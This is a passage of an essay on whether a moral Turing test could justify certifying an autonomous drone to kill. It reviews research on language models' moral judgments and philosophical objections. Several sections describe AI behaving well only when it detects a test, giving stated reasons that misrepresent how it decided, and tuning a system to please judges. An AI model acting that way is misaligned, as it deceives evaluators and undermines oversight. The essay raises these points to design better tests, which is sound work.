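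A pilot before the main experiment included people with expertise in ethics. Of the 17 experts who responded, most were academics and the rest were clergy. Eleven of them chose directly between the two authors' advice without knowing who wrote which, and they picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. MBA students were almost evenly divided, and laypeople preferred GPT-4 nearly 60% of the time. The experts' choices suggest that laypeople's good opinion of the model isn't just ignorance, but the sample is too small to settle much. Given the statistical uncertainty, experts' rate of preferring GPT-4 could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

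*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, found that Americans rated advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist Appiah's. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance. Some of the columns used may have been in GPT-4o's training data, a problem Meincke and colleagues avoided by using columns published after GPT-4's release.

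The questions people send to The Ethicist have no established correct answers, so raters could judge only how good the advice seemed to them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results call for caution because the questions are so hard. The results do seem to show that a language model can write moral advice that people find as good as an eminent philosopher's, but it is much harder to test whether following that advice would be a good idea.

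### Tidy cases and messy ones

The columnist's readers also help the model by describing their problem and explaining what bothers them about it. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models still do well without this help.

In the first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions about twelve short moral stories from earlier research. The researchers also collected answers from 22 members of the public and chose the best one for each story. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five skills tested, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four, but the margins were small. GPT-4o's largest lead was in identifying the morally important features of a story, where its answers would beat the human ones about 58% of the time.

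The second experiment used twelve new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. These scenarios are closer to a drone's task, where the only sign that a family lives in a building might be some washing on a line.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and more recent ones can identify much of what matters morally. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* asked models to write marking schemes for moral cases and found that their schemes contained more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' schemes as the reverse. But much weaker models did nearly as well at listing considerations. The very small LLaMA 3.2 3B captured 81% of those the philosophers listed, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was wider, at 54% to 71%, when the models had to write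 an analysis of the case. Listing the relevant considerations seems easier than writing the analysis. Another AI model did the scoring, so these figures don't measure what human judges would think.

The same paper describes a less encouraging 2025 result, in which models that take in images did far worse than people at understanding social and physical norms in first-person video. Models improve quickly, so this result may already be out of date. The test is still closer to a drone's task than any newspaper column is, and a certifier would want it repeated with the drone's own model.

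### What happens when a few words change

An AI system can also agree closely with people on one set of cases but make serious mistakes on cases that look almost the same. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) showed this with a simple experiment in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, which challenges the idea that psychologists could replace human participants with language models. An earlier study had supported this idea by finding that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

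Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, so that the text looked similar but meant something very different. They had 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check, each rate either the original or the reworded versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each. One was Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

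The models' ratings were almost identical to people's on the original scenarios, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Here are four of the wording changes, with the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Original act, then the reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94, then +0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
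| Executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops, then laying them off | −2.49, then +0.04 | −4.00, then −3.61 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, then rightfully convicted ones | +2.60, then −1.35 | +3.86, then +3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information, then taking his hand | −2.30, then −1.16 | −3.94, then −2.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated laying off enemy soldiers nearly as harshly as shooting them. A test that only covered executing prisoners would not have revealed this problem, because GPT-4o-mini would have scored perfectly. Across all 30 scenarios, changing the wording shifted people's average ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25.

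Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text that looks similar, but not reliably to text with a similar meaning. But the fall in correlation is partly a statistical effect, because people's ratings of the reworded acts were clustered closer to the middle of the scale, leaving less variation for a model to match. Some of the new sentences are also bizarre (one has a man closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito), and people disagreed about them a lot. In the last row of the table, GPT-4o-mini changed its rating slightly more than people did. The models are also old or small by current standards, and newer ones might handle all 30 scenarios easily.

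But a certifier can use the method on a model of any age. Testers could take cases that a drone gets right and change one fact that ought to change its decision. For example, the men by a truck might now be raising their hands, or the truck might be carrying stretchers. If the drone makes the same decision, it was not responding to that fact.

The opposite test changes something that shouldn't matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences no longer held. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' moral judgments also match people's well in some languages and badly in others. This would be a problem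 for an alliance whose members gave the same system orders in several languages.

Another 2025 study, reported by PsyPost, found that models favour inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do. They also favour one answer over the other in yes-or-no questions, a bias people don't show. In a weapon, a bias towards "no" would be safe or dangerous depending on how engineers phrased the question. The system would tend to hold its fire if asked "Should I fire?" but go ahead if asked "Should I call off the attack?" Maier, who co-wrote the study, warned that advice can be compelling without being sound, and gave the high ratings for GPT-4o's advice as an example.

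### Battlefield triage

The nearest military counterpart to these experiments is In the Moment, a programme on medical triage run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. The programme focused on decisions where experts disagree and there may be no single right answer. It aimed to measure how a particular person tends to decide and then make an AI decide the same way.

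*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of such a test. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible choices as high or low on one of six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. The researchers then described an attribute to a language model and told it to act like someone high or low on it. The model scored a point for each choice that matched the target. The researchers averaged the scores within each attribute, then across all six.

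The best model, Llama 2 13B, matched about half of the targets without such instructions. With them, and with repeated sampling to smooth out random variation, it matched 83% of the high targets and 86% of the low ones. So the researchers could push it towards the low end of these attributes, one of which was fairness, about as reliably as towards the high end. This is useful for imitating a wide range of people, but a high score shows only that the model hit its target, not whether the target was good.

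McVay and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested the idea on medical personnel from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. They used four attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone favours patients connected to their own unit.
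- **Personal safety** is how much priority someone gives to their own safety when there is danger during triage.
- **Search or stay** is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Each participant completed an assessment of their own tendencies. They then saw decisions by an AI that matched them closely, one that matched them badly and an unadjusted baseline AI, and rated how much they trusted each. The alignment score measured how closely an AI's decisions matched the participant's own.

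The researchers recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64 of them. People trusted an AI more when its alignment score was higher, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Yet when participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

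These two results are compatible. Trust ratings vary for many reasons, including how generously each person scores, and this variation can hide a small preference. A forced choice avoids that problem because someone who slightly prefers one system can still choose it every time. But a choice between two machines doesn't show whether a medic would rather make the decision personally.

McVay and colleagues also report that the assessments predicted how people behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality version of the task, including the order in which they treated patients. This addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments by connecting questionnaire answers with behaviour. However, this evidence is about humans, and a certifier would need the same kind of evidence about the machine.

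The bigger problem is that the alignment score can reward decisions that violate the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick soldiers. The convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who gets treated first. Suppose a medic would treat a friend from the same unit before a stranger who is bleeding faster. An AI that did the same would get a high alignment score on affiliation focus, and an AI that treated the stranger first, as the convention requires, would get a lower one. Merit focus raises a similar problem, since the same rule applies to a soldier who caused the explosion.

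A defender of the programme could reply that it studies hard choices, so these attributes may matter only when patients need help about equally urgently. That would make the problem less serious, but the convention has no exception for close calls, and loyalty to one's own unit is not a medical reason. The defender could also say that measuring an attribute is different from endorsing it, and that commanders could align an AI with a medic on searching or staying but set its affiliation focus to zero. That seems a sensible precaution, but the AI would then follow the law instead of the medic on that attribute, and if the trust results are any guide, a medic who strongly favours their own unit would trust it slightly less.

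Many people seem to want AIs to reason in a familiar way, even when the AIs are used to kill. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 people in the US about three imaginary AIs that were equally accurate. One hid its reasoning, one reasoned in a foreign way, and one reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. A significant majority preferred the last one in 5 of 16 areas, including military targeting. The description probably helped, since few people would reject an AI described as thoughtful and informed. The survey also stipulated that the AIs were equally accurate, whereas a certifier has to find out how accurate a system is.

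In the Moment didn't test weapons, but someone could use its method to match a drone to its pilot. A pilot who gave little weight to a hospital beside the road would then get a drone that did the same, and would probably trust it a bit more than a stricter one.

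## Does passing show that a machine reasons about morality?

An AI can reproduce a medic's choices, as in DARPA's triage programme, without sharing the medic's reasons. Critics of the moral Turing test think the same could be true of any machine that passes. Judges learn what the machine decided, and perhaps how it justified it, but not how it reached the decision. If the critics are right, the argument for certifying the drone fails at its second premise, that a pass is evidence of competent judgment as well as good imitation.

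### Same answers, different processes

We can write out the objection in four steps.

1. Two systems can give the same answers to moral questions even though one weighs the moral considerations and the other doesn't.
2. A moral Turing test compares only what systems say or do.
3. So the test can't tell these two systems apart.
4. So a pass doesn't show that a machine weighs moral considerations.

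The simplest example of a machine that could pass without reasoning about morality is a lookup table. Suppose a drone's engineers obtain the 1,000 scenarios the certifier plans to use, ask a group of thoughtful officers what the drone should do in each one, and store the answers. During the test, the drone looks up each scenario and does what the officers recommended, so it passes by relying entirely on their judgment.

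This trick stops working as soon as the testers use scenarios that the engineers didn't expect, and a bigger table wouldn't help much. If scenarios can differ in 100 yes-or-no ways, such as whether anyone is in the taxi, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to put in a table. A machine that does well on many new and varied cases must be doing something other than looking up answers.

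A machine that passes might still be imitating moral reasoning. Language models learn from human writing that includes many moral justifications, so a model could learn which phrases usually follow which kinds of story. A drone could, for example, run two separate programs, one that decides whether to fire based only on the speed of the vehicles and another that then writes a justification for the decision. If the drone held its fire near a hospital because the supply trucks there were moving slowly, the second program could still write that the danger to the patients outweighed the value of destroying the supplies. Judges would probably approve of that reason, but they couldn't use it to predict what the drone would do when the trucks sped up.

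How much this matters depends on what "the same answers" means in the first step. If two systems agree only on the questions in the test, they differ on others, and better questions could reveal where. If they agree on everything, including what they would do in every possible situation, no behavioural test could distinguish them, but a certifier who cares only about conduct wouldn't need to. (Whether killing without the right reasons is wrong in itself is a separate question.) So the practical danger is a drone that matches good judgment in the test but not in combat.

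### Deception, bad reasoning and low standards

Arnold and Scheutz trace the problem to imitation. They think a test of whether a machine resembles a human can't establish whether it is moral, even if the judges compare actions instead of conversations. They argue that the test is vulnerable to deception, inadequate reasoning and inferior moral performance.

The charge of deception is right about the original test, which rewards engineers for making a machine misleading. The typing mistakes in Garcia and colleagues' study made a model harder to identify but didn't make it any wiser. The comparative test removes much of this incentive because it involves no guessing. Engineers could still tune a machine to please the judges, or build one that behaves well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did for years with diesel cars that ran their pollution controls fully only during emissions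 tests. Behavioural trials in general have this weakness, whether or not they compare machines with people.

The charge of inadequate reasoning is that judges may accept a good answer that came from a bad process. Defenders of the test often reply that we judge other people by their behaviour too. An officer's superiors, for example, decide whether to trust her with a command by watching what she does and asking her to explain it.

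This reply is partly right, but it leaves out what we already know about people. When an officer explains proportionality well, we can assume she can also recognise a hospital and tell dismissing soldiers from shooting them, because nearly everyone who can give that explanation can do both. GPT-4o-mini could rate executing prisoners harshly and then rate laying them off almost as harshly. The same answer is therefore weaker evidence of competence when it comes from a machine, at least until people have as much experience with that kind of machine as they have with officers.

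The last objection is that a machine can pass while performing worse than it could. Suppose a drone could avoid nine in ten of the civilian deaths that human pilots cause. It could still pass the comparative test if its operators set it to be no more careful than a pilot. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as the only requirement, but it doesn't tell us whether the drone reasons, because the operators of a machine that reasons well could still set its standard of care too low.

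Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification of the machine's decision process. Without such verification, testers can still make imitation harder by asking questions that a machine is unlikely to answer well unless it responds to the right considerations.

### Do computers understand what they process?

Some critics doubt that any computer responds to moral considerations. Stahl argues in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that computers process data without grasping what it means. He defines information as data with meaning, and thinks that nobody can make a moral judgment without information in this sense.

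Stahl gives the example of someone pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. Whether this was wrong depends on further facts. Perhaps a reckless skater was about to hit her, she had asked for a push, a bird had startled the person who pushed her, or that person wanted a lorry to run her over. Any real situation contains endless facts like these, and Stahl argues that no algorithm can settle in advance which are relevant. People can tell because they live in the situation and share a social world with the others in it. He suggests that a computer would need something similar, probably including a body, emotions and the ability to learn to take part in moral life as children do.

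Stahl therefore thought it unlikely that a computer would pass the moral Turing test any time soon. This prediction looks worse now than in 2004. GPT-4 failed the original test in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, but not because its answers were worse than the students'. GPT-4 has no body and had no childhood, but it learned from a vast record of people using language. Stahl himself relies on Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use in the language. He could object that reading about a practice differs from taking part in it, but that difference affected the written answers less than he expected.

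His point about relevance is stronger. It fits the trouble several models had with Kilov and colleagues' cluttered scenarios, and testers can check whether later models do better.

A later model that picked out the relevant facts in unfamiliar scenes as reliably as people do could still be said to understand nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued this with his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The man doesn't understand the conversation, and Searle thinks that a computer running a program doesn't either. Philosophers still disagree about this. But if the drone reliably treats a hospital as a hospital, a certifier can call it competent without claiming that it knows what a hospital is in Searle's sense.

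Stahl concedes that his argument applies to the computers of his time and that it would be hard to show that computers can never understand meaning. He also admits that some humans might fail the test. He thinks that if a computer did pass, people would need another debate about what that meant for its moral status.

### The exchange between Bohn and Proudfoot

Two philosophers took up that debate twenty years later. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*, argues that the test is a good sufficiency test for whether an AI acts morally, meaning that passing is enough to show that it does, though an AI that fails might still act morally.

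This defense avoids several of the complaints against the test. A drone that is too patient to pass for a human pilot, or that can't hold a conversation, may still be acting morally. However, the objection from different processes concerns machines that pass when they shouldn't, so Bohn's restriction doesn't answer it. Someone who defends a sufficiency test has to hold either that acting morally doesn't require any particular inner process, or that a machine without the right process would fail a hard enough test.

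Bohn's defence of the test doesn't require machines to have feelings. In the University of Agder's *It's easier said than done to teach ethics and morality*, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming him. A machine with no feelings could still pull a drowning child out of a river, and the child would be just as safe. Whether the machine would have acted morally, or only usefully, depends on how much its reasons matter.

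Proudfoot replied to Bohn later in 2024 with *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*. How far the two tests differ depends on what Turing's test was for, and she thinks most people have misunderstood its purpose. In *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020), she rejects both the behaviourist interpretation, that intelligence consists in behaving in the right way, and the inductive one, that such behaviour is evidence of intelligence. She argues that neither of these usual interpretations fits what Turing wrote about intelligence in 1948 and 1952, or explains why he designed the test as he did.

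Her own interpretation is that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it. Colour is a standard comparison, since a tomato is, roughly, red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Turing did write in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

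These interpretations have very different consequences for a weapon. If being moral just consists in behaving well, there is no hidden process for the judges to miss. But good behaviour then includes what the drone would do in situations that nobody has tested, and no finite test can cover them all. A certifier needs the interpretation that a pass is inductive evidence, because testers can try to strengthen that evidence.

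Response-dependence seems much less plausible for morality than for colour. A strike on a hospital doesn't become acceptable because a panel read a persuasive justification and approved. It is more plausible that the judges' approval settles the matter if they must be careful, impartial and fully informed, but real panels aren't like that. So if Proudfoot is right about Turing, the justification for Turing's game doesn't carry over to a moral test just because the test copies its format.

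Bohn defended the test again in a three-page reply, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). For certification, Turing's intentions matter less than what it means to call a pass "sufficient". A pass does not guarantee moral conduct, as the drone that has learned to avoid red crosses shows. Bohn's position is much easier to accept if "sufficient" means that passing a hard test is strong evidence, but then someone has to show that the test was hard.

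### Does it matter that nobody is home?

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm consider whether a machine's lack of an inner life should count against it. They point out that we call a woman generous because she acts generously, and ask why we should demand more of robots. Against this, they cite Aristotle's distinction between being good and merely acting well, and Kant's view that an action has to come from a sense of duty. For engineering purposes they favour judging machines by their behaviour, arguing that performance is all we have to judge either people or machines by.

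Judges in a moral Turing test see only a machine's behaviour, much as we see only the behaviour of other people. But engineers can also record what happens inside a drone's software, change one input, and run the same decision again, which nobody can do with an officer. So the comparison with people justifies using behaviour as evidence, but not ignoring the other evidence available from a machine.

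Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also separate reasoning about morality from making moral decisions. They follow the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who thinks a genuine ethical decision involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest, so whoever makes it must be able to choose the selfish option. They argue that a robot doesn't need this freedom to pass a moral Turing test, but does need a way to represent what free choice is.

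They propose doing this with the philosopher Arthur Prior's logic of branching time, in which the present leads to several possible futures. Let *p* be some state of affairs, F(*x*)*p* mean that *p* will be the case after a time *x*, M mean "it is possible that" and O mean "it is obligatory that". One rule they consider, which they call the Kantian principle, is

O F(*x*)*p* → M F(*x*)*p*

If we ought to bring something about by a certain time, it must be possible to do so by then. If no action would stop the convoy within ten minutes without endangering the hospital, the drone can't have a duty to do that. It has to give up one of the two aims or wait longer.

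Unlike a lookup table, a drone that worked through rules like this would be reasoning, because engineers could follow each step from the description of the scene to the verdict. It would do so without feelings or temptations. So a machine could reason about morality without an inner life, although it may not be a full ethical agent without one.

Reasoning correctly isn't enough for good judgment either. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm cite the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a drowning detective instead of a twelve-year-old girl because it calculates that he is more likely to survive. The detective is sure a human would have tried to save the girl. They use the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup's idea that ethics begins with one person's life being in another's hands, and conclude that any formal system will eventually reach a verdict people are right to reject.

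The film isn't a very good example, because rescuers often do have to consider who is likely to live, and plenty of people would agree with the robot. But the general point holds for the drone. Its logic could be flawless while its list of relevant facts left something out, such as that the hospital had just taken in evacuees from next door. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm don't think this limitation disqualifies a machine from passing, because real life keeps forcing people to revise their moral thinking too.

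Beavers (2011) is more worried about substituting behaviour for an inner life. On the view behind the moral Turing test, a conscience may be enough to make something a moral agent, but it is not required. Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents then disappears, and Beavers thinks the result is a kind of ethical nihilism, because morality loses its connection with conscience and accountability. This would be a serious problem if passing made the drone a moral agent, but certifying a drone as competent doesn't imply that it is one.

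### Telling competence from imitation

Recent research on language models has mostly set aside the question of inner life and tried to design tests that imitators fail. The most prominent proposal is *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues. It starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that we often use people's competence to explain their performance. This inference is risky with language models because nothing about how they are built guarantees that the process that produces a moral answer resembles the reasoning given in it.

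Memorisation makes it even riskier to infer moral reasoning from a pass. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), the roadmap's co-author Joshua May thinks that models have in effect memorised the moral test questions that experts wrote for humans, along with the commentary on them. A model that gives an excellent answer to the trolley problem may be repeating one it has memorised. The drone's lookup table was an implausible way to handle every situation, but something like it could work quite well on famous dilemmas.

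Haas and colleagues recommend combining confirmatory tests, which are designed to find evidence of competence, with adversarial tests, which are designed to reveal its absence. The adversarial questions should be new to the models. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. Few people have written about such a case, so a model can't rely on familiar commentary.

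They also want testers to vary details of each case that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers need to make both kinds of change, because a drone that never fires would pass a test that only repaints the taxi, and a drone that reacts to every change would pass one that only puts a child inside it.

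Haas was more optimistic in the earlier *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, where she argued that principles from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could help people design machines that pass. That argument is compatible with the later work, which is about how much such a machine's answers would prove.

May doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent, although he thinks future ones might be. But he also complains that people credit models with moral expertise when nobody has a proper test for it. If nobody has such a test, we can reasonably conclude only that we don't know how competent current models are, not that they are incompetent. The difference hardly matters for a weapon, because a certifier shouldn't approve it in either case.

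Other researchers test whether a model can defend its reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses argument schemes, common patterns of argument that each come with a set of critical questions. Suppose the drone's argument for firing is that the strike will stop the enemy's supplies. A tester could ask how likely the strike is to stop them, what other effects it would have, and whether there is a safer way. The idea is that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail to defend the particular steps of its argument when a tester challenges them.

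Answering follow-up questions is harder to fake than giving a single justification. But human writing contains many objections and replies, so a good enough imitator could learn to do this too. A drone's language program might also produce a strong defense of an argument that its targeting program never used.

A more basic check is whether a model's commitments are stable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring competence by structural conditions such as stability, instead of by comparison with humans, before anyone decides which values the model should have. This approach would appeal to a military alliance whose members disagree about values, since none of them would want a system that contradicts itself.

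Models have done badly on this kind of check. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) gave models fables and asked them to choose the right moral from several options, including some designed to catch models that were only matching words. Larger models did better, but even the best ones rejected their own answers about 20% of the time, depending on how the researchers framed the choice. Training models for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. The roadmap, as quoted by UAB, describes a worse case, in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of picking from a list.

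These contradictions show that one good answer is poor evidence that a model has a settled view. They don't prove that the model is only imitating, because people's moral judgments also shift with the wording of a question, and interpreting a fable is different from deciding what to do. Newer models may also be more consistent.

### Do a model's stated reasons drive its answers?

To assess a machine's justifications, judges need to know whether its stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the decision. Stated reasons are often unfaithful. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent the causes of their answers. For example, if the correct option is (A) in every worked example, a model may start choosing (A) and justify the choice with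 plausible reasons that never mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that later models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, also routinely gave reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

Kasat and colleagues tested the moral reasoning of 13 language models on six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Each model answered under three kinds of instruction, including one to respond as a moral philosopher. Other AI models then sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

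About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4, which concerns rules and social order, and only about 20% reason at stages 5 and 6, but 86% of the models' answers were at those two stages. Even the smallest model's answers were mostly at these stages, and the type of instruction made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They think training on human approval taught the models to talk like people with mature moral views without the development that normally produces such views.

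This is suggestive but falls well short of showing that the models don't reason. A chess program can play well without first making a beginner's mistakes, and a model that learned from philosophers' writing could skip the stages children go through. The models' answers to all six dilemmas were also at very similar stages, and Kasat and colleagues describe them as logically indistinguishable. But two completely different arguments can both appeal to universal principles.

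Their most relevant test compared the stage of each model's stated reasoning with the choice it made. Most choices broadly fitted the reasons given, and the overall relationship was strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, some models gave higher-stage justifications for choices that the researchers placed at a lower stage, a pattern they call moral decoupling. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

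The gap is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. A person at any stage can decide to steal the drug or not to. More fundamentally, even a perfect match between a machine's reasons and its choices wouldn't show that the reasons drive the choices. The drone with two programs would score perfectly, because its second program reads each decision and writes a justification to fit, but those justifications have no influence on the decisions.

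To find out whether a reason had any influence, testers have to change it. If the drone's stated reason for holding fire was the hospital, they can remove the hospital from the simulation and run the mission again. If the drone now fires, the hospital made a difference. If it still holds fire, either the stated reason was false or the drone had another sufficient reason, such as the taxi, which the testers can then remove too. Testers can use the justification to decide what to change, but they shouldn't credit the drone for it until they have checked it.

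### What a pass does support

Passing a test can be good evidence of competence without being proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often an imitator would pass. Suppose a competent drone would pass a test 90% of the time and an imitator would pass it 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought the drone was equally likely to be competent or an imitator should be 60% confident that it is competent after it passes. If harder questions cut the imitator's chance to 10%, a pass should make the same person 90% confident. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 50% after a pass on the harder test.

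These numbers are invented, but they show why a pass can still be evidence of competence despite the objection from different processes. A pass on familiar questions is almost no evidence, because imitators do well on those too. Most experiments so far have used short written cases, and several have used famous dilemmas, so even the models' best results are only modest evidence of competence. Those results are decent evidence that the models will write acceptable answers to similar questions.

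A pass is stronger evidence of moral reasoning if the cases are new, if nobody has marked the important facts, and if the machine's decisions change when a relevant fact changes but not when an irrelevant one does. A drone that passed hundreds of simulated convoy missions on those terms would give a certifier good reason to think it responds to the presence of hospitals and families near a road. But those results would be much weaker support for sending the same drone over a crowded market, where the people it has to tell apart are on foot and some fighters aren't in uniform.

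## Does a machine that kills need the right reasons or only the right conduct?

Suppose the drone passes every test anyone can think of, including the crowded market. On its mission against the convoy, it acts exactly as a careful officer would. It waits until the trucks are past the hospital but still inside the kill zone, checks that the taxi is empty, and fires one small missile, which kills two enemy drivers and harms nobody else.

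Some philosophers think sending the drone would still be wrong in a way that sending the officer wouldn't be. If they are right, the certifier has a problem that better test results can't solve.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that machines can't exercise moral judgment, because it can't be reduced to rules, and that they can't act for the right reasons, which killing in war requires. They were looking for an objection that differs from most complaints about autonomous weapons, which concern faults that engineers might fix, such as poor sensors. Many of those complaints also apply equally to driverless cars.

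### Can rules capture moral judgment?

*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the argument about rules in three steps. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to an exhaustive list of principles. Nobody can do that, so a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

For the second step, Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however carefully it is written, will seem wrong in some cases. A rule against firing near hospitals would protect a long-empty hospital but not a school gym full of wounded people. Engineers could amend the rule for both cases, but there would always be others they had not covered.

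This argument rejects the claim that passing the test is evidence of competent judgment, which is the second premise in the reasoning from passing the test to permission to kill. If the drone can't judge at all, something other than judgment must explain its good results.

However, the argument is much weaker against systems that learn from examples. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, programmers don't have to write down moral principles if the machine can work out its own from many cases. That was mostly a hope in 2015, but GPT-4 has since produced advice that many readers preferred to an ethics columnist's, and nobody wrote the rules by which it did so. McDowell denied that people could draw up adequate rules, and a model like this doesn't need them to. He could therefore be right even if a trained model judged well and its billions of numbers, which are still a program, counted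 as a code for moral judgment.

The philosopher Seumas Miller's (2025) version of the objection also covers learning systems. He argues that moral properties such as innocence can't be reduced to physical ones, so a machine can only track non-moral proxies for them, and learning only gives it better proxies. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms who aren't close to other bipeds. A soldier with his hands raised and a rifle still on his back fits that description.

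Miller doubts that any proxy will reliably match the moral property it stands for. This seems too pessimistic, because people also rely on physical signs, such as raised hands, to recognise a surrender. Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so there is a pattern for a machine to find, although it may be extremely complicated. Miller's argument is a reason to doubt that a drone will ever behave flawlessly, but it doesn't show what would be wrong with one that did.

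### The soldier who obeys the rules from bad motives

The argument about reasons applies even to a flawless drone. Just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, requires states to go to war with the right intention. Purves and colleagues think that individual soldiers need right intentions too, and trace this idea to Augustine and Aquinas.

To support the view that a machine that kills needs the right reasons, Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers who behave correctly. One is a racist who is glad of the chance to kill people he hates, but kills only those the rules of war allow. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules without being able to see why they matter. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, and Purves and colleagues think we should feel the same about the drone. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires,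 or at least the attitude of treating something as a reason, and they doubt that a machine can have these. If it can't, the drone that waits for the trucks to pass the hospital isn't doing so for the patients' sake, as the careful officer is.

So Purves and colleagues reject the third premise, that competent judgment and good conduct are all the morality a killing machine needs.

An obvious reply is that armies already contain some sociopaths, because recruiters can't always identify them. Purves and colleagues answer that foreseeing that a few will get in is importantly different from adopting a policy of sending many of them to fight.

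But it's not clear that the examples show that killing requires the right reasons. We have practical reasons to worry about the racist soldier, who might behave very differently when nobody is watching or when the rules leave him a choice. The example stipulates that he always behaves well, but it's hard to make our intuitions take that into account. If we could, we might conclude that he is a terrible person who has killed only people he was permitted to kill. That criticism of his character wouldn't apply to the drone, which has no character.

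In later work with Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that their objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones, such as hatred. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, caring about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* makes a similar argument for preferring autonomous weapons to ordinary troops.

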